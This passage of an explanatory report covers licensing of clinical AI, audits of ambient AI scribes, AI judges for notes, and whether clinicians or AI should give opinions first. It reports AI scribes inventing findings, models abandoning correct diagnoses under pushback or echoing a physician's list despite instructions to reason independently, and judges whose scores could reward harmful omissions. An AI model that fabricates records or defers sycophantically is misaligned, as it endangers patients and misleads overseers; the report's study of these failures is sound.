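Utah's agreements are temporary and each covers one company. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* a more permanent arrangement in which clinical AI would be licensed. (Emanuel argued in the same journal three months later that a doctor's supervision can make a good AI's results worse.) Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician quoted by TechTarget, also favours licensing, with common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practise.

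Utah's slides for the medical board outline how such a system could work. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, and the state would then monitor the AI through a "digital residency", named after the supervised years a new doctor spends in a hospital. After that, the state's licensing division would enforce professional standards, as it does for doctors. The slides also list permanent supervision by a physician and evidence from formal clinical trials as possibilities.

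The main attraction of licensing is that an AI would have to keep meeting a standard after its first approval, and a regulator could withdraw its licence. Staged review already resembles a residency. Licensing would also give every company the same test, whereas Utah's pilots differ, with an agreement rate of over 99% in one and no specified figure in another.

An AI's licence would have to differ from a doctor's in two ways. A doctor's licence covers a wide range of work because training and examinations are reasonably good evidence of general competence. An AI that safely renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets may be poor at choosing a first treatment, so its licence would have to name the task, the patients and the drugs. A doctor's abilities also change gradually, while a company can replace an AI's underlying model overnight and affect every patient at once. Michelle Mello,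 a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The licence would therefore need to cover only one version, with new tests after any substantial change.

Licensing an AI would still leave open how good it has to be. According to HealthDay, John Whyte of the AMA told the Los Angeles Times that an AI practising on its own should meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubts it can. To apply that standard to prescription renewals, a regulator would first have to measure how often physicians make harmful mistakes, which none of Utah's published figures do.

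## Who should write, check and sign the clinical record?

An AI that renews prescriptions needs an accurate record of what the patient takes and why. AI systems now draft many of the notes in such records. One company's ambient scribe drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026). Once a clinician signs a note, the next doctor, the pharmacist and any AI that uses the record will usually treat it as fact.

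### From conversation to signed note

Clinicians and AI systems currently divide the steps of documentation roughly like this:

| Step | What AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the conversation | Records it, turns speech into text and labels the speakers | Tells the patient and starts the recording |
| Drafting | Selects what matters and writes the note | Corrects the draft |
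| Coding | Suggests codes for diagnoses and billing | Confirms or changes them |
| Reconciling with earlier records | Fills in known details and summarises old results | Decides which entry is right when old and new conflict |
| Sign-off | Nothing | Accepts the note as their own |

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford use an AI scribe. The doctor records the visit with a phone app. Within minutes after the recording ends, a draft note appears in the patient's record under four headings: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor edits the draft, and a further section documents that she told the patient about the recording and reviewed the text.

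An ambient scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe the recording, other software to work out who said what, and a language model to write the draft note. Older dictation software only typed what the doctor dictated, but an ambient scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can leave things out, attribute statements to the wrong person or make things up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

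Coding and reconciling need more from the clinician than the table suggests. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, a clinician in a University of Pennsylvania pilot said the draft wasn't good enough to close the visit and bill for it. For reconciling, Pan, Liu and Liu give the example of a fluent AI summary of a breathless patient's history that omits a recent change of medication. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, they want the clinician to check such summaries against the source for accuracy, dates and omissions, which uses some of the time the summary saved.

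### Where errors enter

AI scribes sometimes mishear drug names. In a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, one transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care), according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. A doctor will probably notice that error, but she is less likely to notice when the skin cream Cetraben becomes cetirizine, an allergy tablet, because both are plausible treatments.

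The second example comes from the most detailed audit so far. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes that resulted. The consultations involved no real patients. Among the errors were:

- Omissions. One scribe often dropped the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, leaving a plan with no stated reason. In another note, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe recorded half that dose.
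- Inventions. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, so this could lead a doctor to withhold it.
- Examinations that never happened. In ten consultations, at least one of two scribes wrote up what the patient had said as if the doctor had examined them, although the transcript showed that no examination took place. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said aloud that she couldn't examine the patient, and the note still described the rash under "physical examination".
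- Plans recorded as done. One note stated that a patient had had a heart tracing that the clinic still had to book.

Reversing a single statement in the record can change treatment. Suppose Mrs Hale tells her doctor, "I'm not taking the apixaban now, it made me bruise." Apixaban is a blood thinner. The speech recognition misses "not", and the draft reads "Taking apixaban. Reports bruising." The doctor skims the draft and signs it. Three weeks later Mrs Hale has a stroke and can't speak. Doctors normally withhold clot-dissolving drugs from people who have recently taken apixaban, because the combination can cause bleeding in the brain, so after reading the note, the emergency doctor doesn't give her one.

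This error would have been hard to catch in any of the later steps. The old medication list also included apixaban, so reconciling it with the note would have shown no conflict. Comparing the note with the transcript wouldn't have helped either, because the transcript was already missing the "not". Correcting it would have required the audio, Mrs Hale or the doctor's memory.

### What the trials measured

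Two randomised trials provide the best evidence on whether AI scribes help clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Paul Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual practice for two months. In the second trial, led from the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three randomly ordered waves of 22 (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). The researchers could then compare clinicians who already had the scribe with those still waiting for it. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software company did not fund the trial.

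| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Nabla: 9.5% less time per note than usual care. DAX: 1.7% less, which could be chance | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day |
| Burnout | Better scores with both scribes, though some differences could be chance | Less exhaustion, no clear change in professional fulfilment |
| Errors | Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | No loss of note quality reported |

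The Wisconsin results come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, which also reports that diagnosis codes became more accurate.

These savings are smaller than earlier work suggested. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that scribes cut documentation time by 69% in a simulation, and DiMe cites pilots with savings of 31% to 47%. The difference may be partly because the UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that documentation time fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds with usual care, a difference of 23 seconds. If the 23 seconds is an average over all visits, and Nabla saved time only in the 29.5% where doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each of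 those.

A larger, non-randomised study had similar results. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. RheumNow reports no significant difference in after-hours work.

The effect on burnout is harder to judge, because doctors rate their own exhaustion and know whether they have a scribe. They also overestimate the benefit. In the pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system's logs showed heavy users saving 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Still, a scribe may make work less tiring without making it much shorter, for example by letting the doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers on the five-institution study,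 says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, concludes that the evidence is still limited and that burnout might not improve at all in a new setting.

Radiologists get a different kind of draft, because the AI writes it from the image. In a 2025 study of nearly 24,000 radiographs at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, AI drafts cut radiologists' average reporting time by 15.5%, from about 189 seconds to 160. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy between those written with and without AI drafts. That is reassuring about common errors, but the sample is too small to show much about rare ones. If half of the 800 were written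 without AI and 1% of those contained a serious error, there would be about four such errors, and the review could easily miss an increase to eight in the AI group. Radiologists have one advantage over other doctors who check AI drafts, because they can still look at the X-ray.

### How often are the notes wrong?

Neither scribe trial gives an error rate that a hospital could use. UCLA's "occasionally" came from a survey of doctors, who can't report errors they didn't notice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes more systematically and found accidental omissions in 18%.

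In the audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. They used AI models to find possible errors and two more AI reviewers to reject any that were defensible. When they told one of these reviewers to judge errors by the looser standard of someone reading a note before signing it, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97% in a sample of 115.

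A supplier's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows how strict the count was. Two clinicians who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 32 of 33, which suggests that the strict count contains few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidate errors they saw to be real. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

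It is also unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors do. Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes for comparison. They cite a study by a scribe company that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), again used AI, this time to check 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections against their transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some material way. Many of the differences were missing facts, which a good short note may leave out on purpose. But a hospital shouldn't assume that its notes were correct before it started using scribes.

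### Why a signature is a weak check

Regulators rely heavily on the clinician's review. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary. Relying on that review makes sense in principle, since the clinician was in the room and knows what happened.

Checking notes carefully could take up most of the time that AI drafting saves. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and saves 22 minutes on documentation, as in Wisconsin. That is 66 seconds per patient, so one extra minute of checking per note would use up nearly all of it. If three notes in ten contain an error, about six of her drafts need correcting each day, but she doesn't know which. After weeks of mostly good drafts, she may well start to skim, which is a form of automation bias. In a trial that measures only time, the minutes she saves by skimming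 would appear as a benefit.

Nobody has yet measured how many of these errors clinicians catch before they sign. Some are probably easy to miss because they look like careful work. For example, when a patient said the pain "started yesterday", one scribe wrote that it began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026".

Telling doctors to read more carefully is unlikely to solve this. A hospital could direct their attention to the places where Fox and colleagues found the most serious errors: allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis given aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. The software might ask the doctor to confirm each drug and dose separately and let her skim the rest. For high-risk decisions, Pan and colleagues similarly suggest having the doctor write a specific reason, because a tick-box encourages automatic approval. If doctors had to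 write a reason for every note, they would soon paste the same sentence into all of them.

Simple rules can prevent some errors without a doctor's attention. For example, if the appointment system lists a visit as a telephone call, a rule can block any text under "physical examination" unless the doctor adds it herself.

Another option is to pay someone else to check the draft. In a Massachusetts programme described in I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025), a human "virtual scribe" reviews and finalises the AI's draft. The scribe has time to be thorough but can't know what the doctor saw or felt during an examination, so the doctor still has to check those findings. Paying the scribe also offsets part of the AI's savings on labour.

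### When the draft and the witnesses disagree

A doctor who disagrees with an AI's reading of an X-ray can order another test. If she disagrees with an AI-drafted note about what a patient told her, she can check it only against her own memory, the patient's memory and perhaps a recording.

When the recording and the doctor's memory differ on what was said, the recording should usually prevail, because by the evening the doctor may have confused two of the day's twenty patients. Someone should listen to the audio, since the transcript may contain the same mistake as the note. They should listen to the whole exchange, because the doctor may change a decision partway through. In one consultation in the audit, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given.

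The recording doesn't include what nobody said aloud. If the doctor felt a swollen gland and didn't mention it, her account should prevail, and she should add the finding herself. The recording also doesn't prove that what someone said was true. If a patient clearly states the wrong dose, the pharmacy's records are better evidence.

Patients should have the last word on what they feel and what they agreed to, unless there is good evidence against them. According to AI Health Pulse's *The consent crisis*, a lawsuit against the Californian provider Sharp alleges that charts stated that patients had consented to being recorded when nobody had asked them. A court has to decide whether that happened, but a standard sentence that software inserts into every note is poor evidence of any particular conversation. When a patient disputes a note and the dispute can't be settled, the fairest record includes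 both versions, with dates.

All this requires that the recording still exists. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most American hospitals delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. ChatCME's *Ambient Scribes Deliver Time Savings but Require New Consent and Oversight Training* describes a urology service that keeps them outside the formal record and deletes them after 30 days. If a hospital deletes everything immediately, neither patients nor researchers can show that a note is wrong. But permanent storage also preserves private remarks that no later doctor needs, and patients who expect the hospital to keep them may say less.

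A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the patient has had a fair chance to read the note and dispute it. A thirty-day limit would have kept the audio available when Mrs Hale had her stroke three weeks later, but not if an error came to light at her next annual check. Hospitals could keep the AI's drafts for longer, since they contain little that the signed notes don't. Comparing the drafts with the signed notes would show how much each doctor changes. A doctor who never changes anything either has an unusually accurate scribe or isn't reading the drafts. Hospitals could find out which by planting a few errors in practice notes.

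### Can another AI check the notes?

Since clinicians can't carefully read every note, some companies use an AI judge, a second model that grades the first one's output against written criteria. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues gave such judges pairs of notes, one intact and one with a planted flaw, and tested whether they gave the flawed note a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when information had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The researchers attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the judge to examine.

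Detection improved when the AI judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. If 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the rate in the audit of three scribes, the judge would catch about 57 of them, miss 97 and wrongly flag 52 intact notes. The judge's detection and false-alarm rates came from a test set, and a hospital would have to reset its threshold for the hospital's own notes.

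A judge can look much better than this if its maker reports only how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of 100 notes, 5 of which leave out an instruction to seek emergency care. The judge passes all 5 and wrongly flags 5 of the good notes. It agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes, but its sensitivity to the dangerous omission is zero. A judge that passed every note would reach 95% agreement. If 50 of the notes had been unsafe, the same ten mistakes would have left the sensitivity at 90%. They also cite a real case in which judges of a decision-support system for children's care passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

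Sometimes clinicians don't agree on what the judge should find. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, an AI auditor read transcripts of 124 urology consultations and flagged possible problems. Three urologists checked the flags against one set of guidelines, but their agreement on which ones mattered was only slight to fair. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist was marking it. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that clinicians settle their disagreements when a criterion has a right answer, such as whether a note kept the emergency instruction. For criteria that may have no right answer, such as whether a note is complete enough, they suggest that a report on the judge show the range of clinicians' opinions and where the judge falls within it.

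A poor judge does more damage if the company also uses its scores to improve the scribe. If the judge doesn't detect missing instructions, the best-scoring version of the scribe may be one that leaves them out, and scores can rise while the notes get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians who don't know the judge's verdicts to review a random sample of notes, including those the judge passed. If they find no dangerous omission in 300 passed notes, then by the rule of three, fewer than about 1% of passed notes are likely to have one. The reviewers should listen to the audio for at least some of these notes, because the transcript can be wrong. A clinician and a judge both working from Mrs Hale's transcript would agree that she was taking apixaban.

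## Should the clinician or the AI give an opinion first?

Two opinions can agree because both rely on the same faulty transcript. They also tend to agree when whoever gives the second has already seen the first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians had access to the AI's list of diagnoses when making their own, and chose one from the list 84.2% of the time. In some visits the clinician would have made the same diagnosis anyway, and in others she may have dropped a different idea. Nobody can tell these visits apart, because nobody recorded what the clinicians thought before seeing the list.

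### Three arrangements

A hospital can arrange the two opinions in three ways:

- AI first. The clinician reads the AI's answer and then gives her own.
- Clinician first. The clinician enters her own view along with the case, and the AI responds to both.
- Separate opinions. The clinician and the AI each record an answer before either has the other's.

The earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases shows how much the choice matters. It assumed separate opinions, and its figures are in the first row of the table below. Suppose instead that the clinician reads the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. When the clinician answers first, suppose the AI adopts her answers at the same rate.

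| Arrangement | Clinician's errors | AI's errors | Visible disagreements | Errors both make | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate opinions | 150 | 100 | 130 | 60 | 6.9% |
| AI first | 125 | 100 | 65 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Clinician first | 150 | 125 | 65 | 105 | 11.2% |

With the AI first, the clinician makes fewer errors, because she is copying the more accurate of the two. A trial that scored only her answers would count this as a success. But she would have contradicted 40 of the AI's errors by herself, and now she contradicts only 20. With the clinician first, the AI copies the less accurate of the two and gets worse, and their agreement becomes less reassuring. (Real clinicians and models may be better at copying right answers than wrong ones, which would soften these effects.)

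A clinician who gives her opinion first can influence the AI's answer only if the software can take in that opinion, as a chatbot can. A program that classifies X-rays or heart sounds receives only the image or the recording, so if the clinician writes down her answer before she looks at the program's, neither answer influences the other.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting the AI first with the clinician answering first. The team, led from Stanford and Microsoft, wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner and tested it with 70 American physicians. They used the same written cases and marking scheme as the trial in which ordinary GPT-4 had given doctors no clear benefit. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before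 answering. In the other group, 43 physicians answered first, pasted in the case with their answers, and then revised or kept those answers. The AI could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticisms of each.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the physician-first group 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The trial had only enough cases to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it can't show that the order is unimportant.

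Both groups did better than the 75% that the physician-first group had scored before using the AI. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the physician-first group's improvement might have come from looking at the case a second time. Neither group beat the AI by itself, which averaged 87%.

On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs repeating. The result is also expected from the table above, because the AI was better than the unaided physicians and the AI-first group had more opportunity to copy it. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about cases where giving an opinion first protects a physician from a wrong suggestion.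 The physician-first group also made use of the AI's advice. After reading its response, they improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The trial's most interesting result came from an unplanned analysis. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but the facilitator suspected from the transcripts that it wasn't doing so. To check, the team took 29 exchanges from each group, matched by case, and compared the AI's diagnoses with lists that physicians had written before using the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the trial's preprint, reports that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of exchanges when it had received the physician's list, and in 3% when it had worked from the case alone.

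That is 14 of 29 exchanges, compared with 1 of 29. If the sample is representative, about 13 of those 14 complete matches would not have occurred without the physician's list. A physician who took such a match as confirmation would mostly have been seeing her own opinion repeated. Bihorac, who discusses the trial, would want to know how the second opinion came about before being reassured by it.

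So neither group had two independent opinions. In the AI-first group, the physicians never recorded their own opinions before reading the AI's analysis, and in the physician-first group, the AI's analysis depended partly on theirs. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's list didn't solve this, because the list was still in the text the model used to generate its answer. It is more reliable for the software to send the model the case alone, store the answer, and only then send both lists for comparison. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an online tool that cites the trial, uses two separate requests in this way and also has the clinician commit to a list before seeing the AI's.

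### What a clinician's opinion does to the AI

Copying can do harm only if the clinician is wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured what happens in that case in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight language models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed each case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached, and repeated this 20 times. One set of reasoning was expert and included the correct diagnosis and sensible next steps. The other was misleading. It left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, some of them dangerous. The instructions again told the models to do their own analysis.

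| Clinician's reasoning | Average change in how often the AI listed the correct diagnosis | Range across the 21 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | +20.4 percentage points | +9.2 to +44.2 |
| Misleading | −5.4 percentage points | +0.2 to −29.8 |

This does not mean that sharing an opinion does four times as much good as harm. The gains occurred when the expert clinician already had the correct diagnosis on her list, so she learned nothing new when the AI repeated it, although the AI also ranked it first more often, which might help her choose. The losses occurred when she had missed the diagnosis and most needed a second opinion. These figures are also averages over models that differed widely. GPT-4o, the oldest, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

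Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. Over the 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

The simplest remedy Lopez and colleagues tested was to add a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. Misleading reasoning had cut the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The added statement removed this loss and kept the benefit of expert reasoning, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. A clinician who is confidently wrong won't think to express doubt, so the software could add the statement to every request.

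Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of an expert's helpful steps. The reduction is partly due to how the researchers counted, because the 32.1% includes any step that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a clinician who sees a single run, as is normal, might never encounter it. Giving the model more time to reason made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

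These remedies matter less if the AI answers before it receives the clinician's view, and the researchers recommend this order for models that are easily swayed. They also tested what happens when the clinician argues with the AI afterwards. GPT-4o switched every time when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 accepted about 27% of the correct arguments and 6% of the wrong ones. Its agreement was better evidence, but it rejected nearly three-quarters of valid corrections. With either model, the software should save the AI's original answer, because the final one may only show that the clinician persisted.

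These exchanges were all simulated, and newer models may behave differently. But the team found a similar result when it repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on data from the trial of 70 physicians. The share of AI lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

### Does it help to record an opinion first?

Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises clinicians to form their own assessment before they consult an AI and asks developers to build software that lets them do so. This is compatible with the advice to let the AI answer first, because Brode is concerned with the clinician's independence and Lopez with the AI's, and separate opinions protect both. Bihorac suggests that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool ask the supplier to show the physician and the AI each recording an impression of the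 same case, and then what happens when they disagree.

The best test of this arrangement so far had discouraging results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants in Germany to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half received the AI's classification before they heard each recording. The other half listened and gave an answer, then received the AI's classification and could change their answer. The researchers controlled the AI's answers so that it was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10.

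Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and recording an answer first made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who recorded an answer first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That gap is weak evidence that recording an answer first does harm. Scores varied so widely within each group of 24 that the gap could be due to chance, and in this block the researchers had paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording.

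The change between participants' first and final answers is more informative. Before seeing the AI's advice, the answer-first group did about equally well in all four blocks. After seeing it, they did worse than they had by themselves in the three blocks where the AI was unreliable, because they abandoned correct answers they had already written down. Their confidence in their own hearing fell faster than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

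The participants had a good reason to defer to the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate. Suppose a listener is right 75% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it will be right in about 89% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. If its accuracy has fallen to 50%, it will be right in only 25% of them, so she should usually keep her own answer. Recording her answer first lets her see when she and the AI disagree, but to decide which answer to use, she also needs to know how accurate the AI is now.

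The study doesn't refute Brode, because it covered one isolated task, without a patient to examine, and few real systems would go from 90% to complete failure within 40 cases. But it does mean a hospital shouldn't count on clinicians' habit of answering first to protect patients from a faulty AI.

### Students

Another argument for having clinicians answer first is that those who always start from the AI's answer may never learn to work without it, or may forget how. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on AI stethoscopes, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) suggest that doctors can keep their skill by comparing what they hear with the software's reading.

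Bihorac describes a preprint that tested something similar with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. The researchers randomised 496 students and analysed 389. A week after the tools were withdrawn, the students tackled one difficult case without help. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had practised without AI.

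The students without AI did worst, so the benefit seems to have come from the questions rather than from thinking alone. The evidence is weak, though. The study used only one case, more than a fifth of the students dropped out of the analysis, and even with only three equal groups, the gap between 14.4% and 9% could easily be chance. A teaching hospital might still prefer software that asks a trainee what she makes of the drooping eyelids over software that only waits for her to type a diagnosis.

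### What separate opinions are good for

Neither the trial of 70 physicians nor the heart-sound experiment shows that clinicians make better decisions when they answer first. But if clinicians and the AI answer separately, a hospital can count their disagreements and use the count to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy. The listener who is right 75% of the time would disagree with an AI that is 96% accurate on about 54 of every 200 recordings. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, she would disagree on about 90. That rise is far too large to be chance, and a department that tracked disagreements would notice it even if none of its doctors did. If the doctors saw the AI's answer first and silently adopted it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the department would see a rise from 27 to 45, which is easier to miss.

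The count doesn't show whether the AI, the clinicians or the patients have changed, so someone would have to investigate. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

Separate opinions also take time. Among the physicians who followed the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial, those who answered first spent 723 seconds on each case and those who started with the AI spent 631. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, the extra 92 seconds per case would add up to about half an hour. A hospital that only wants to monitor the AI could avoid most of this by requiring a separate first opinion on a random tenth of cases, chosen before anyone opens the AI's answer. That would add about three minutes a day, but in the other cases the hospital would have no record of a clinician dropping a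 correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer.

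## How should a disagreement be shown to the clinician?

Once the clinician and the AI have each recorded an answer, software can list every case where they differ. Alerting the clinician to all of them would take up her time, and many of the alerts would be wrong. A hospital therefore has to choose which disagreements she sees, when she sees them, how hard they are to ignore and what evidence comes with them.

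### When and how forcefully

Suppose software finds a fracture on a wrist X-ray and the emergency doctor sees nothing wrong. If a message appears while she is still looking, she can act on it at once, but it may influence her before she has formed her own opinion. If it appears when she signs the report, she has already formed her opinion, and the patient is probably still in the building. A colleague can check the X-ray the next morning without interrupting anyone, but someone then has to call the patient back. That delay is tolerable for a small fracture but could be fatal for bleeding in the brain, so the latest safe time to show a disagreement depends on how quickly a mistake does harm.

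The hospital also has to decide how much the message should demand of her.

| Force | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log | The software records the disagreement and shows nothing | It can't help this patient |
| Passive mark | A symbol appears beside the result, and the clinician can open it | She may overlook it |
| Interruption | A message covers the screen until she closes it | She may close it unread |
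| Required response | She must change or confirm her answer before she can continue | It slows her down even when she is right |

A soft stop is a brief prompt that asks for one more click, and a hard stop is a block that halts the work. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, note that hard stops often lead staff to unsafe workarounds. They tested a soft stop on simulated psychologists, who could accept, change or defer an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. Across 480,000 simulations based on 276 interviews, a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%.

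No human clinician took part in the simulation, and its rules use friction to turn an unlikely override into an acceptance, so some increase in acceptance was built in. Higher acceptance is also an improvement only where the AI is right. Still, the simulation illustrates a mistake a hospital could easily make. If accepting the AI's answer takes one click and rejecting it takes three, a tired clinician will tend to accept, so both choices should take the same effort.

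### Eleven false flags for every true one

Suppose software checks 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 patients who have the condition and 990 of the 9,900 who don't, which is 11 false flags for every true one. A clinician who sees such flags all day learns that most of them are wrong and stops reading them carefully. This response, known as alert fatigue, is sensible for the average flag, but it means she will also ignore some of the 90 true ones.

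Showing only disagreements helps less than one might expect. Suppose the clinician would recognise 80 of the 100 sick patients on her own and wrongly suspect the condition in 5% of the healthy ones, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would already agree with 72 of the true flags and about 50 of the false ones. If the software hides those, she sees about 960 flags instead of 1,080, and only 18 of them concern a sick patient she missed. That leaves 52 false flags for every useful one, because hiding agreements removes most of the true flags but few of the false ones.

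A stricter setting can help more patients even though it detects fewer. Suppose the software screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition, and the hospital changes the threshold so that sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 99%. The software then produces 70 true flags and 99 false ones. If clinicians act on 80% of the true flags, 56 patients are helped. If they acted on only 40% of the 90 true flags at the original, noisier setting, it helped 36. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own.

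The hospital also has to consider what happens if the clinician is wrong. Let q be the probability that the AI is right and the clinician wrong, H the harm she would prevent by changing her answer, and c the cost of interrupting her. If she follows true flags and ignores false ones, an interruption is worthwhile when

qH > c.

Suppose c is 1. On one chest X-ray, there is a 2% chance that she has missed a collapsed lung, with a harm of 500. On another, there is a 40% chance that she has missed an old, healed rib fracture, with a harm of 1. The expected benefit is 10 for the lung and 0.4 for the rib. A rule based only on probability would interrupt her about the rib and not about the lung. If c is only 0.1 for a passive mark, the rib fracture could still be marked that way.

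False flags sometimes persuade people to abandon a right answer, and the hospital should subtract that harm too. If one in ten false warnings about a collapsed lung led to a needless scan with a harm of 20, the expected loss would be about 2 per flag, and the interruption would still be worthwhile. If one in ten led to a needless procedure with a harm of 200, the loss would be almost 20 per flag, more than the benefit. In that case, the message should recommend a second look at the X-ray rather than immediate treatment.

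### A traffic light in Nairobi

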